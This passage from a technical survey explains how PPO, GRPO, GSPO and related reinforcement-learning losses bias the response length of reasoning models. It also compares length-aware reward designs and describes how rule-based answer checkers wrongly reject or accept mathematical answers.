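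The PPO code in the SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero projects shared GRPO's bias. Both projects had reproduced R1-Zero's growth in response length, which suggested that the growth did not depend on GRPO. The shared bias weakens this argument for treating longer responses as a natural result of learning to reason.

### How PPO penalizes a failed attempt

PPO can lengthen wrong answers in another way, through the setting λ. Let δ_t be the change in the value model's prediction from one token to the next. At the last token, δ is the actual reward minus the final prediction, a difference that Fatemi and colleagues call R. The advantage of a token adds up the current and later changes, multiplying by λ for every step into the future:

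$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Suppose the predictions hardly change until the end. Then only R matters, and a token j places before the end gets an advantage of λ^j R. With λ at 0.95, the last token gets all of R, while a token 100 places earlier gets 0.6% of it. For a long response, the advantages add up to about R/(1−λ), or 20R, regardless of length. Dividing by the number of tokens T gives the main term in Fatemi and colleagues' theorem:

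$$\text{average loss}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

up to a positive factor. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the loss is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. Training tries to lower the loss, so a wrong answer costs a tenth as much when it is ten times as long. For a correct answer with R = +0.5, the loss is −0.01 at 1,000 tokens and −0.001 at 10,000, so the shorter response does better.

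The 1/T in this result comes from the division that Liu and colleagues found in PPO code. Without that division, the total would be 20R at any length. The theorem is about the loss's value, but training changes the model through the gradient, so a lower loss for long wrong responses doesn't by itself prove that the model will write more of them.

The advantage formula gives a more direct reason to expect longer wrong answers. When λ is below 1 and the predictions are flat, the penalty for a wrong answer falls almost entirely on the last few dozen tokens, where the model gives its answer and stops. Training makes that ending less likely and leaves the thousands of tokens before it nearly unchanged. The model should therefore learn to delay the ending, with or without the division by T.

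This effect occurs only if the value model fails to predict the wrong answer. If it predicts −0.5 from the first token and the reward is −0.5, every advantage is zero and training doesn't push the model towards longer text. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions lag behind because they start near zero and a penalty keeps each version of the value model close to the last. The theorem allows the predictions to drift by up to ε per token, which adds an error of up to about ε/(1−λ). At 10,000 tokens, a drift of only 0.00005 per token makes this bound as large as the main term. The bound is too high, though, because the changes over a response add up to the difference between its last and first predictions. With drift, the average loss is close to the formula above with R replaced by the reward minus the first prediction, so the effect fades as the value model learns to predict failure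 from the problem alone.

To test the theorem, Fatemi and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems from OlympiadBench. They chose problems that the model never solved, even with extensive sampling, so every response received a reward of −0.5. They set λ to 0.95 and capped responses at 20,000 tokens. During training, responses grew longer and the loss fell.

The growth in this run is strong evidence that training can lengthen responses without improving them. No response was correct, so the model could not have learned that longer reasoning leads to right answers. The link between length and loss is weaker evidence than Fatemi and colleagues take it to be, because the loss would have fallen as the value model learned to expect −0.5, even if length had stayed the same. A second run without the division by T would have shown how much of the growth depended on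 it.

The same problems had the opposite effect under GRPO. Because every advantage was zero, only the KL penalty remained, and Fatemi and colleagues found that responses quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty, but the usual GRPO formula averages the penalty over tokens, so a short response doesn't necessarily incur a smaller one. GRPO's length bias can affect only responses to problems that the model sometimes solves, whereas PPO can lengthen responses to problems that it never solves.

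On problems that the model sometimes solved, both methods shortened responses. Fatemi and colleagues used three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, with average initial success rates of 37.5%, 25% and 16%. In every case, responses became shorter as accuracy rose. They expected this because both methods favour short responses when the answer is correct. However, each run used only four problems, so the model may also have learned the answers and needed less working to reach them.

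Fatemi and colleagues advise against setting λ to 1, although that would spread R over the whole response. In their run with λ = 1 on OlympiadBench problems, the value model's targets grew exponentially from about step 100, even though the reward stayed at −0.5. The target is the advantage plus the current prediction, and at λ = 1 this sum equals the reward. The growth must therefore have come from something outside their theorem, such as a per-token penalty or a bug in the code. DeepSeek's comparison on MATH favoured λ = 1.

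PPO's per-token KL penalty discourages long responses. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) describes a PPO run with λ = 0.95 in which the researchers added a length bonus because they thought this penalty could keep the model from learning long reasoning. Whether PPO lengthens responses therefore depends on the size of the KL penalty as well as on λ.

### The dispute over the end token

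Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues consider only the denominator in their account of GRPO. A response ten times as long also has ten times as many terms in its sum, so the numerator and denominator grow together. This is true of the value of the loss, because just after sampling the average over a response equals that response's advantage, whatever its length.

In an unbiased policy gradient update, tokens with the same advantage get the same weight. Dividing by length gives each token in a longer response less weight, no matter how many tokens are summed. Fatemi and colleagues use this fact to prove that GRPO favours shorter correct responses. They compare the first tokens of a short and a long correct response, and the short one usually gets the stronger push because its divisor is smaller. The same comparison between two wrong responses gives Liu and colleagues' result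 that GRPO favours longer wrong responses, since the shorter one is pushed down harder.

An alternative explanation concerns the end token, the token that ends a response. When the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of the end token lowers the loss, so the model becomes more likely to continue. But the proof holds the rest of the response fixed, while a real update also lowers the probability of every earlier token. Since each of those tokens continued the response, making them less likely can make stopping more likely.

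A simple model shows how these effects combine. Suppose that at each position the model either stops, with probability q = 1/1,000, or continues, so its responses average 1,000 tokens. Consider only wrong responses with an advantage of −1. The log-probability of a response of L tokens changes with q at the rate

$$\frac{1}{q}-\frac{L-1}{1-q}$$

The first term comes from the end token and the second from all the decisions to continue. Because the advantage is negative, a positive value means the update makes stopping less likely.

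| Length of wrong response | Without division | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | +500 | +1.0 |
| 5,000 tokens | −4,004 | −0.8 |
| Average over all lengths | 0 | +5.9 |

If the loss isn't divided by response length, short wrong responses make stopping less likely and long ones make it more likely, and the two effects cancel exactly. Dividing by length reduces the influence of the long responses, so on average the update makes stopping less likely and wrong responses get longer. For correct responses the effects are reversed, so dividing by length makes them shorter.

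Under GRPO, penalizing the end token lengthens responses only because of the division by length that Liu and colleagues criticize. Under PPO with λ below 1, the cancellation fails even without that division if the value model's predictions are flat. The end token then receives the full penalty, while the decisions to continue have a combined weight of at most 19 at λ = 0.95, compared with 999 for a response of average length under equal weighting. The end-token argument therefore works better for PPO than for GRPO, the method for which Fatemi and colleagues made it.

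Samineni and colleagues say the primary driver of longer responses is that GRPO gives every token the same advantage, which they call "uniform credit distribution". Elsewhere they blame uniform credit combined with scaling by length. The combined explanation is better because, in the simple model, giving every token the same advantage has no average effect on length unless the loss is also divided by length. Shen and colleagues likewise show that crediting a token with rewards it could not have influenced adds noise but doesn't change the expected gradient.

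### Why GSPO can shorten responses

A newer method, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), also divides by length but can make responses shorter. GRPO's separate probability ratios for each token can fluctuate widely in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks, and this makes training unstable. GSPO replaces them with one ratio for the whole response:

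$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

Here π_old is the policy that generated response y_i to problem x. The exponent makes s_i the geometric mean of the token ratios. It also puts a factor of 1/L_i into the gradient, so in the example group the tokens of the two wrong responses again have weights of −1/500 and −1/5,000.

Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute the difference to clipping. GRPO clips individual tokens, whereas GSPO drops a whole response from the update when its ratio moves too far. In their experiments, the ratio could rise by 0.25% for a correct response but fall by only 0.2% for a wrong one. They reason that wrong responses reach their limit sooner and GSPO drops them more often, so correct responses dominate the update. If GSPO dropped both wrong responses in the worked group, the remaining weights would be +1/500 and +1/1,000,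 and the shorter correct response would be reinforced more strongly per token.

They saw this shortening when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on ViRL39K, a set of visual reasoning problems. With all other settings the same, responses grew under GRPO and shrank sharply under GSPO. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because they didn't report how many correct and wrong responses the clipping removed.

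Their remedy, length-unbiased sequence policy optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's term in the GSPO objective by that response's length. This cancels the 1/L_i in the gradient, so tokens with the same advantage get equal weights, as in Dr. GRPO. Clipping still removes whole responses, so the update is unbiased only before clipping takes effect.

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained two text models with each method on mathematics problems:

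| Model and method | Average response length (tokens) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, GSPO | 2,611 | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, LUSPO | 3,940 | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, GSPO | 6,757 | 76.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, LUSPO | 11,014 | 83.6% | 76.3% |

With LUSPO, responses were 50% to 60% longer and accuracy was higher on both competitions. The largest gain was 17.1 points on AIME 2025, partly because GSPO had improved on the untrained model by only 2 points there. On six visual benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct averaged 45.6% with LUSPO, 44.0% with GRPO and 43.6% with GSPO, although LUSPO did worse than the other two methods on one of the six.

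Liu, Yin and colleagues treat the faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability. Their results don't establish this, because LUSPO changes how much each response influences training as well as how long the responses become. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the same division kept length down. The division can therefore raise or lower average length, depending on whether correct or wrong responses have more influence on the updates.

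The training problems also affect response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues expanded ViRL39K with mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning, the vision model's responses grew even under GSPO, because the harder problems had a stronger effect than the loss function, which favours shorter text.

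## Rewards that take length into account

Removing the length bias from a loss does not make a model concise, because a correct response still gets the same reward at 500 tokens as at 5,000. Many researchers make the reward depend on length as well as correctness. Some set one length limit for every problem, while others compare each response's length with that of other solutions to the same problem. The difficulty is discouraging padding without also discouraging the reasoning that hard problems need.

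### One limit for every problem

Truncation rewards a response only if it is correct and fits within a limit of T tokens:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot\mathbf{1}[L\le T]$$

Here L is the length of the response, and **1**[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct response of 4,001 tokens gets no reward, the same as a wrong one. Generation can stop at the limit, which reduces the compute needed for training. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a variant called ThinkPrune, which tightens the limit over three rounds of training, from 4,096 to 3,072 to 2,048 tokens.

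Cutting responses off adds noise to the reward, because some of them were on their way to the right answer. *DAPO* (2025) tries two remedies. Overlong filtering leaves the cut-off responses out of the loss. Soft overlong punishment subtracts a penalty that grows gradually over the last C tokens before the limit:

$$\text{penalty}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le T-C\\ (L-T+C)/C & T-C<L\le T\\ 1 & L>T\end{cases}$$

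With T at 4,000 and C at 1,000, a response of 3,500 tokens loses 0.5.

No single length limit suits all problems. In the *TRiMS* (2026) experiments, responses to easy problems typically ended within 2,048 tokens, so a limit of 4,096 gave no incentive to shorten them, while harder problems needed more tokens. TRiMS therefore adapts the limit to each group of responses, based on their lengths and which of them are correct.

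### Limits that depend on the problem

RLOO-LP, a method by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, compares each correct response with the other correct responses to the same problem:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the correct responses' lengths, σ is the logistic function, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A long solution to a hard problem loses little reward if the other correct solutions are just as long. The method computes each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other responses in the group from its own reward, without dividing by the rewards' standard deviation.

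The adaptive length penalty (ALP) uses the success rate as a measure of difficulty:

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-\beta L\max(p,\,1/G)$$

where p is the share of the G responses that are correct. In a group of 16, each token costs 15 times as much when 15 responses are correct as when only one is. Wrong responses pay the penalty too.

Group relative reward rescaling (GR3) multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, define it as

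$$r=\frac{R}{1+\alpha L/\bar L}$$

where R is the original reward and L̄ is the average length of all responses in the group. Because a wrong response has R = 0, its length doesn't matter. For right-or-wrong rewards, this is equivalent to subtracting a penalty from correct responses only, as the researchers acknowledge. Multiplication has a further use when a reward model gives continuous scores, since low-scoring responses then gain little from being short.

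History-aware policy optimization (HAPO) compares a response with the shortest correct one that the model has produced for the same problem at any earlier point in training. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, call this record h and compute

$$f=\cos\!\left(\min\!\left(\frac{\pi L}{2h},\,\pi\right)\right)$$

A correct response receives 1 + w·max(f, c), and a wrong one receives w·min(f, 0). The researchers set w to 1 and c to −0.7. In their example, the model first computes tan 60° correctly in 500 tokens, which sets the record. A wrong response of 400 tokens then receives 0 rather than a penalty, because it might be a step towards a shorter solution. A correct response of 167 tokens receives 1.87 and becomes the new record.

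The following table applies these rewards to four correct responses to one problem, three of 1,000 tokens and one of 5,000.

| Reward | What it uses | Reward at 1,000 tokens | Reward at 5,000 tokens | Long response minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, T = 4,000 | A fixed budget | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| RLOO-LP, α = 0.4 | Lengths of correct responses | 0.856 | 0.660 | −0.15 |
| ALP, β = 0.0001 | Success rate | 0.900 | 0.500 | −0.30 |
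| GR3, α = 0.33 | Average length of the group | 0.858 | 0.548 | −0.23 |
| HAPO, record of 1,000 | Shortest past success | 1 | 0.3 | −0.53 |

For RLOO-LP, the mean length is 2,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 1,732. The long response lies 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, where the logistic function is 0.850, so its reward is 1 − 0.4 × 0.850 = 0.660. The group's mean reward is 0.807.

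### Correct responses with negative advantages

Under every reward in the table, the long response scores below the group's mean, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the root cause of the accuracy lost to length penalties.

GRPO magnifies the effect. In every row of the table, it divides by the standard deviation and gives the long response an advantage of −1.73 and each short one +0.58. A wrong response among three right ones would receive the same −1.73. A smaller α doesn't help, because it shrinks the reward differences and the standard deviation by the same factor. Without a length penalty, all four advantages would have been zero and the group would have had no effect.

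Li, Lou and colleagues prove a version of this for GR3. When every response in a group is correct, those longer than average receive negative advantages no matter how small α is. They therefore leave out groups in which every response earns the maximum reward. For the remaining groups, they choose the largest α at which a correct response of average length almost always scores at least the group's mean.

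ALP's results also suggest that GRPO can turn a negligible penalty into a strong one. Li, Chen and colleagues set β as low as one billionth, so even an 8,000-token response lost less than 0.00001 in reward. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still averaged 2,170 tokens after training, compared with about 3,000 when they trained it without a penalty using two other methods. Such a penalty has almost no effect in a group with both right and wrong responses, but when all are right or all are wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO enlarges that difference by dividing by the rewards' standard deviation.

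In groups with both correct and wrong responses, correct ones are less likely to get a negative advantage than the main example in *DRPO* suggests. In that example, three responses are correct and three are wrong, and the longest correct one, at 4,000 tokens, gets an advantage of −0.17. But the rewards correspond to RLOO-LP with α = 1, the strongest setting. With α = 0.4, the same response would score 0.28 above the mean. Under RLOO-LP, a correct response always gets a reward above 1 − α, while the group's mean reward is below the share of correct responses. At α = 0.4, a correct response can therefore fall below the mean only if more than 60% of the group is correct.

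A negative advantage is not a mistake in itself, since subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. If the model can already solve a problem in 1,000 tokens, the penalty is meant to move probability away from a 5,000-token solution. The penalty does harm if the model also loses habits that harder problems require, such as checking a result or trying a second approach.

### Keeping the signal for correct responses positive

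Decoupled reward policy optimization (DRPO) compares the lengths of correct responses only with each other. Each correct response o receives a weight

$$\omega(o)=\frac{e^{(1-L_o/C)/\lambda}}{\sum_{o'\ \text{correct}}e^{(1-L_{o'}/C)/\lambda}}$$

where C is the maximum length and a smaller λ favours short responses more strongly. The training objective for one problem is

$$\sum_{o\ \text{correct}}\omega(o)\,s(o)-\tau\log\!\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_{o\ \text{wrong}}e^{s(o)/\tau}\Big)$$

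where s(o) is the average log-probability of the response's tokens and τ controls how much the penalty concentrates on wrong responses that the model finds likely. The first part raises the probability of correct responses and the second lowers that of wrong ones.

With C at 8,000 and λ at 0.5, the three short responses in the example have weights of 0.30 each and the long one has a weight of 0.11. With λ at 0.1, the long one's weight falls to 0.002. A response with such a small positive weight can still become less likely as the others gain, because probabilities must add up to 1.

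Li, Chen and colleagues trained three distilled R1 models for 1,000 steps on the DeepScaleR dataset, which has about 40,000 competition problems. Across four mathematics benchmarks, compared with the same training without length weights, DRPO shortened the 7B model's responses from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens, and the model lost 2.6% of its accuracy. RLOO-LP shortened them from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens, and the model lost 7.1%. On GSM8K, DRPO shortened the 1.5B model's responses from 1,563 to 356 tokens, with an accuracy loss of 1.1%.

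The advantage was less clear on AIME. The researchers scored each method by subtracting ten times its relative loss in accuracy from its relative saving in length. DRPO's score on AIME was negative at every setting for the 1.5B and 7B models. For an 8B Llama model, it was slightly positive but lower than RLOO-LP's. The models could use only about 8,000 tokens in both training and testing, so the experiment could not measure what they would have lost on problems that need more.

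DRPO also shares the length bias of the original GRPO loss, because its score s(o) averages over the tokens of each response. This bias does more damage when response lengths vary more. Nohara and colleagues found both methods unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong responses were much longer than correct ones, but stable on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length among responses to the same problem was 1.1 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 times the mean for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

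### How to treat the length of wrong responses

A reward that penalizes long wrong responses can teach a model to give up. Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used a length reward based on the shortest and longest responses in the group:

$$\ell=\frac12-\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

Correct responses receive ℓ in addition to their ordinary reward, and wrong ones receive ℓ only if it is negative. Suppose all four responses to a hard problem are wrong, three at 1,000 tokens and one at 5,000. The long one receives −0.5 and the others 0, so the problem only trains the model to write less.

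Moonshot introduced this reward only late in training. *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization* (Yuan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested it from the start of training in a setup based on DeepScaleR. Responses shrank to 9 tokens and accuracy fell to 0% on all five mathematics benchmarks, compared with an average of 47.2% for ordinary training.

They made three changes to prevent this. Only correct responses receive the length reward. A correct response receives the full amount if its length is within a set distance of the shortest correct one (200 tokens in their logic experiments). The length reward also switches off whenever accuracy on the current batch falls too far below the best so far. With these changes, accuracy averaged 48.0%, and responses at the end of training averaged 1,700 tokens instead of 3,072.

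Some designs do the opposite and reward wrong responses for being longer. The cosine reward of Edward Yeo and colleagues moves smoothly from one value for very short responses, a, to another at the maximum length, b:

$$r(L)=b+\frac{a-b}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Correct and wrong responses are scored separately. For example, as a response gets longer, the reward could fall from 2 to 1 if the answer is correct and rise from −1 to 0 if it is wrong. This encourages the model to be brief when it has solved a problem and to keep trying when it hasn't. Laser-DE, a variant of a reward called Laser, favours wrong responses that exceed a target length. This is meant to encourage exploration, but on problems the model never solves, these rewards favour any extra text, useful or not. HAPO's reward also uses a cosine but never favours longer wrong responses.

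Leaving some responses out of training can have equally large effects. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a target of 4,000 tokens but let it generate up to 16,000. They then removed different kinds of responses from the update:

| Responses removed | Result |
|---|---|
| All wrong responses | After 400 steps, entropy exploded and responses became very short |
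| Correct responses over the target and wrong ones under it | Similar collapse |
| All responses over the target | After 200 steps, the model began to exceed the target, almost always with wrong answers |
| Only correct responses over the target | Longer responses and higher accuracy than with plain truncation |

In the first two cases, every short response left in training was correct and every long one received a reward of 0, so the model could learn that being short was enough to earn a reward. In the third, overlong responses were not penalized. In the last result, accuracy rose when long correct responses were no longer treated as failures.

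The third case may also explain why Nohara and colleagues could not reproduce the shortening reported for group filtered policy optimization (GFPO). This method samples a larger group of responses and trains only on some of them, such as the shortest or those with the most reward per token. They kept the shortest 8 of 16 responses, and in both models they tried, responses grew longer than with DAPO without its overlong punishment. They suspect that the filter removed long wrong responses, so the model never learned to avoid them. They tested only the simplest version of GFPO, so the version based on reward per token may still shorten responses.

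### Making truncation work

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) argue that how a model is trained with a length penalty matters more than the penalty's formula. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with a limit of 4,000 tokens and identified three reasons why plain truncation reduces accuracy.

Tight limits make the advantage estimates noisier. Before training, the average variance within a group was 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with 16,000. The researchers still subtract each group's mean reward but divide by the standard deviation across the whole batch. On AIME 2024, this raised accuracy by about 3 points over GRPO at a similar length. The change should also help with graded length penalties, because small differences within one group stay small.

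The second problem is entropy collapse, in which the model settles on a narrow set of responses too early and stops exploring. GRPO's clipping contributes to this by blocking updates to about 1% of tokens, many of them words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" that begin a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper clipping threshold lets training reinforce these words when they lead to correct answers. With the higher threshold, entropy recovered after an initial drop.

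The third problem is that many groups carry no information. Early in training, all 16 responses received no reward on about half the problems, mostly because they exceeded the length limit. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of problems. The researchers discard both kinds of group and sample more problems until the batch is full. With this step, responses first shrank and then grew again as harder problems entered the training, whereas without it they settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the permitted length.

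With all three changes, the 7B model's average response length over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 7,747 to 2,405 tokens, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five. The researchers also combined the same training methods with other length rewards, including Laser and a cosine reward. Each gave a different balance between accuracy and length, but none was clearly better.

Wu and colleagues reached a similar view after experiments that used about 200,000 GPU-hours. They describe two stages of training with a length reward. In the first, responses shrink quickly, from about 6,000 to 2,000 tokens in their runs. In the second, length stays nearly constant while accuracy recovers, so a developer who stops after the first stage will overestimate how much shortening responses reduces accuracy.

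Whether training reached the second stage depended on the choice of problems. When the model trained only on problems it solved at most half the time, response length and accuracy collapsed because there were too few correct responses to reinforce. Training only on easier problems was stable and worked about as well as training on the full dataset, even on AIME 2025. Generating more responses per problem also helped but required more computation.

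Wu and colleagues got the best balance by stopping generation at the target length of 4,000 tokens. This limit keeps wrong responses closer in length to right ones, so the model is less likely to learn that short responses are correct. They recommend combining it with easy problems and 24 responses per problem.

### Accuracy on problems that need long solutions

A fair test of a length reward compares a model trained with it to one trained the same way without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises accuracy and sometimes shortens responses, so a comparison with the untrained model can hide a loss of accuracy caused by the length reward.

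According to Huang and colleagues, HAPO shortened three small models' responses by 33% to 59% and lowered their accuracy by 2 to 5 points compared with before training. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average accuracy fell from 64.1% to 62.2% and length fell from 7,710 to 3,937 tokens. But training the same model on correctness alone raised accuracy to 66.0% and reduced length to 5,674 tokens, so adding the length reward lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The largest loss from the length reward was on AIME 2024, where DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview scored 40.1% without it and 31.2% with it.

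HAPO's record can only get shorter, so one lucky guess can set a length that no properly reasoned solution matches. With the paper's settings, every correct response more than about 1.5 times as long as the record gets the same reward of 0.3, so a very long solution earns as much as a somewhat long one.

Li, Lou and colleagues compared several methods after 800 steps of training on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

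| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | MATH500 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no length reward | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
| Truncation at 4,000 | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Truncation at 8,000 | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| RLOO-LP's reward, α = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| RLOO-LP's reward, α = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

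On MATH500, truncation at 4,000 tokens saved three-quarters of the tokens and truncation at 8,000 saved half, both with almost no loss of accuracy. On AIME, accuracy fell by about 9 points with the 4,000-token limit and about 6 points with the 8,000-token limit. RLOO-LP's reward preserved accuracy on AIME but lowered it on the easier problems. For example, when asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote a single line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

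The researchers blame RLOO-LP's division by the standard deviation of the response lengths. On easy problems, responses have similar lengths, so the standard deviation is small and trivial differences count as large ones. Lengths of 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,004 tokens produce the same rewards as the earlier example with 5,000. GR3 divides by the mean length instead, so four extra tokens barely change the reward.

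GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards probably made this worse. Li, Lou and colleagues used GRPO advantages, which are the same for any α in all-correct groups. Even α = 0.01 lowered their MATH500 score by 11 points. Li, Chen and colleagues used RLOO-LP's original advantages, without that division, and for the 1.5B and 7B models found the worst results on AIME instead. RLOO-LP's weakness may therefore depend as much on how the code computes advantages as on the reward.

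For the 7B model, GR3 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.4% to 60.1% with 40% fewer tokens than the original model. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 39.4% to 46.9% with 39% fewer tokens, although the paper's introduction gives the reduction as over 40%. GRPO without a length reward reached 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 44.7% on AIME 2025. GR3 scored 2 to 3 points higher than GRPO with about 30% fewer tokens, a gain of less than one problem on each 30-problem test. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, GR3 scored 41.6%, slightly below GRPO's 42.4%.

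The same paper disputes part of DLER's result. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured 55.6% on AIME 2024 for their 7B model, just above the original's 55.4%. When Li, Lou and colleagues tested the released model, it scored 49.5%, below the original's 52.4%, and it also scored lower than the original on AIME 2025. They confirmed that DLER improved accuracy on the easier benchmarks and for the 1.5B model. Truncation can thus work well on most problems but lower accuracy on those that need more than 4,000 tokens.

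Training for shorter responses may reduce accuracy more in stronger models. Liu, Dong and colleagues applied their method with a limit of 6,000 tokens to an 8B Nemotron model that scored 66.4% on AIME 2024. Responses became about 55% shorter across five benchmarks, but the AIME score fell to 63.5%. The researchers suspect that public training problems were too easy for this model. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest quarter of the parameter changes, scaled down by 30%, to the original model. The resulting model scored 66.7% and kept most of the reduction in length.

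Wu and colleagues tested their recommendations on six Qwen3 models, allowing most of them 8,000 to 16,000 tokens in training. On AIME 2025, single-response accuracy rose or stayed the same for all six:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Pass@8 before and after | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% → 24.6% | 26.7% → 36.7% | 14,900 → 8,900 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% → 38.8% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 17,700 → 11,200 |
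| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% → 46.7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 9,100 → 4,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8% → 76.3% | 90.0% → 86.7% | 20,900 → 16,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8% → 67.1% | 86.7% → 83.3% | 17,900 → 12,800 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8% → 60.8% | 83.3% → 76.7% | 6,900 → 5,100 |

Pass@8 is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts. It fell for the three models with the highest initial accuracy, by one problem for two of them and two problems for the largest. These drops are small but consistent with training that makes familiar solutions shorter and more reliable while making rare, difficult ones less likely.

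The token budget used for testing can also reverse the ranking of rewards. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, Kimi's reward did best when the model had only 2,000 tokens to answer, but accuracy collapsed when it had 32,000. With Laser, accuracy at 32,000 tokens fell, then recovered as training continued. A developer who tests only with a small budget could therefore choose a reward that has damaged the model's ability to solve harder problems.

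## Errors in checking final answers

A reward for short correct responses depends on a verifier to identify the correct ones, and verifiers make mistakes. They can reject right answers (false negatives) or accept wrong ones (false positives). The harm depends on how often these errors occur and whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### Extracting, normalizing and comparing

An answer checker for mathematics extracts the final answer from its box, normalizes the text by removing differences in spacing, units and typesetting commands, and then compares the result with the reference answer.

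Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a response ends in 0.5. The checker extracts 0.5 correctly, and normalization changes neither string. If the checker then compares the strings character by character, it rejects the response. It accepts the response if it instead converts both strings to numbers or uses algebra software to test whether their difference is zero. Even then, it may reject "one half".

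When a checker rejects a correct answer, training can make the solution that produced it less likely. Suppose two of four responses are correct, one ending in 1/2 and the other in 0.5. If the checker rejects 0.5, that response's GRPO advantage falls from +1, which would make it more likely, to −0.58, which makes it less likely.

Small differences in a verifier's configuration can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit by E. Xin of four configurations of widely used mathematical verifiers. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were rewritten but mathematically identical to the reference. Looser comparison, however, can let wrong answers through. The same audit found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more, which is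 consistent with a tolerance of one part in 10,000.

### How often checkers err

Two measures describe a checker's accuracy. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three rule-based checkers, using responses from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to problems from four mathematical training sets. GPT-4o supplied the correct verdicts, and it agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision was at least 0.99 on every mathematical set. Recall was lower:

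| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mainly matches strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. The rules still rejected 45° where the reference was π/4, and a written-out polynomial where the reference was a binomial coefficient. Recall was also lower for responses from stronger models. The researchers attribute this to the fact that only the stronger models solve hard problems with complicated answers. If they are right, a checker will reject a larger share of right answers as the policy improves.

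According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (2025), a paper on false negatives in mathematical training, audited 226,000 rejected responses and found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so the checker may have rejected a much smaller share of right answers. For example, if a model is right 86% of the time and a checker rejects a tenth of its right answers, the checker wrongly rejects 8.6% of all responses and rightly rejects 14%, so about 38% of its rejections are errors.

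### Why some checkers reject and others accept

An answer checker accepts only answers that its rules can match to a single reference answer. Most of its errors are false negatives, because a correct answer can be written in many forms and a wrong answer rarely matches by accident.

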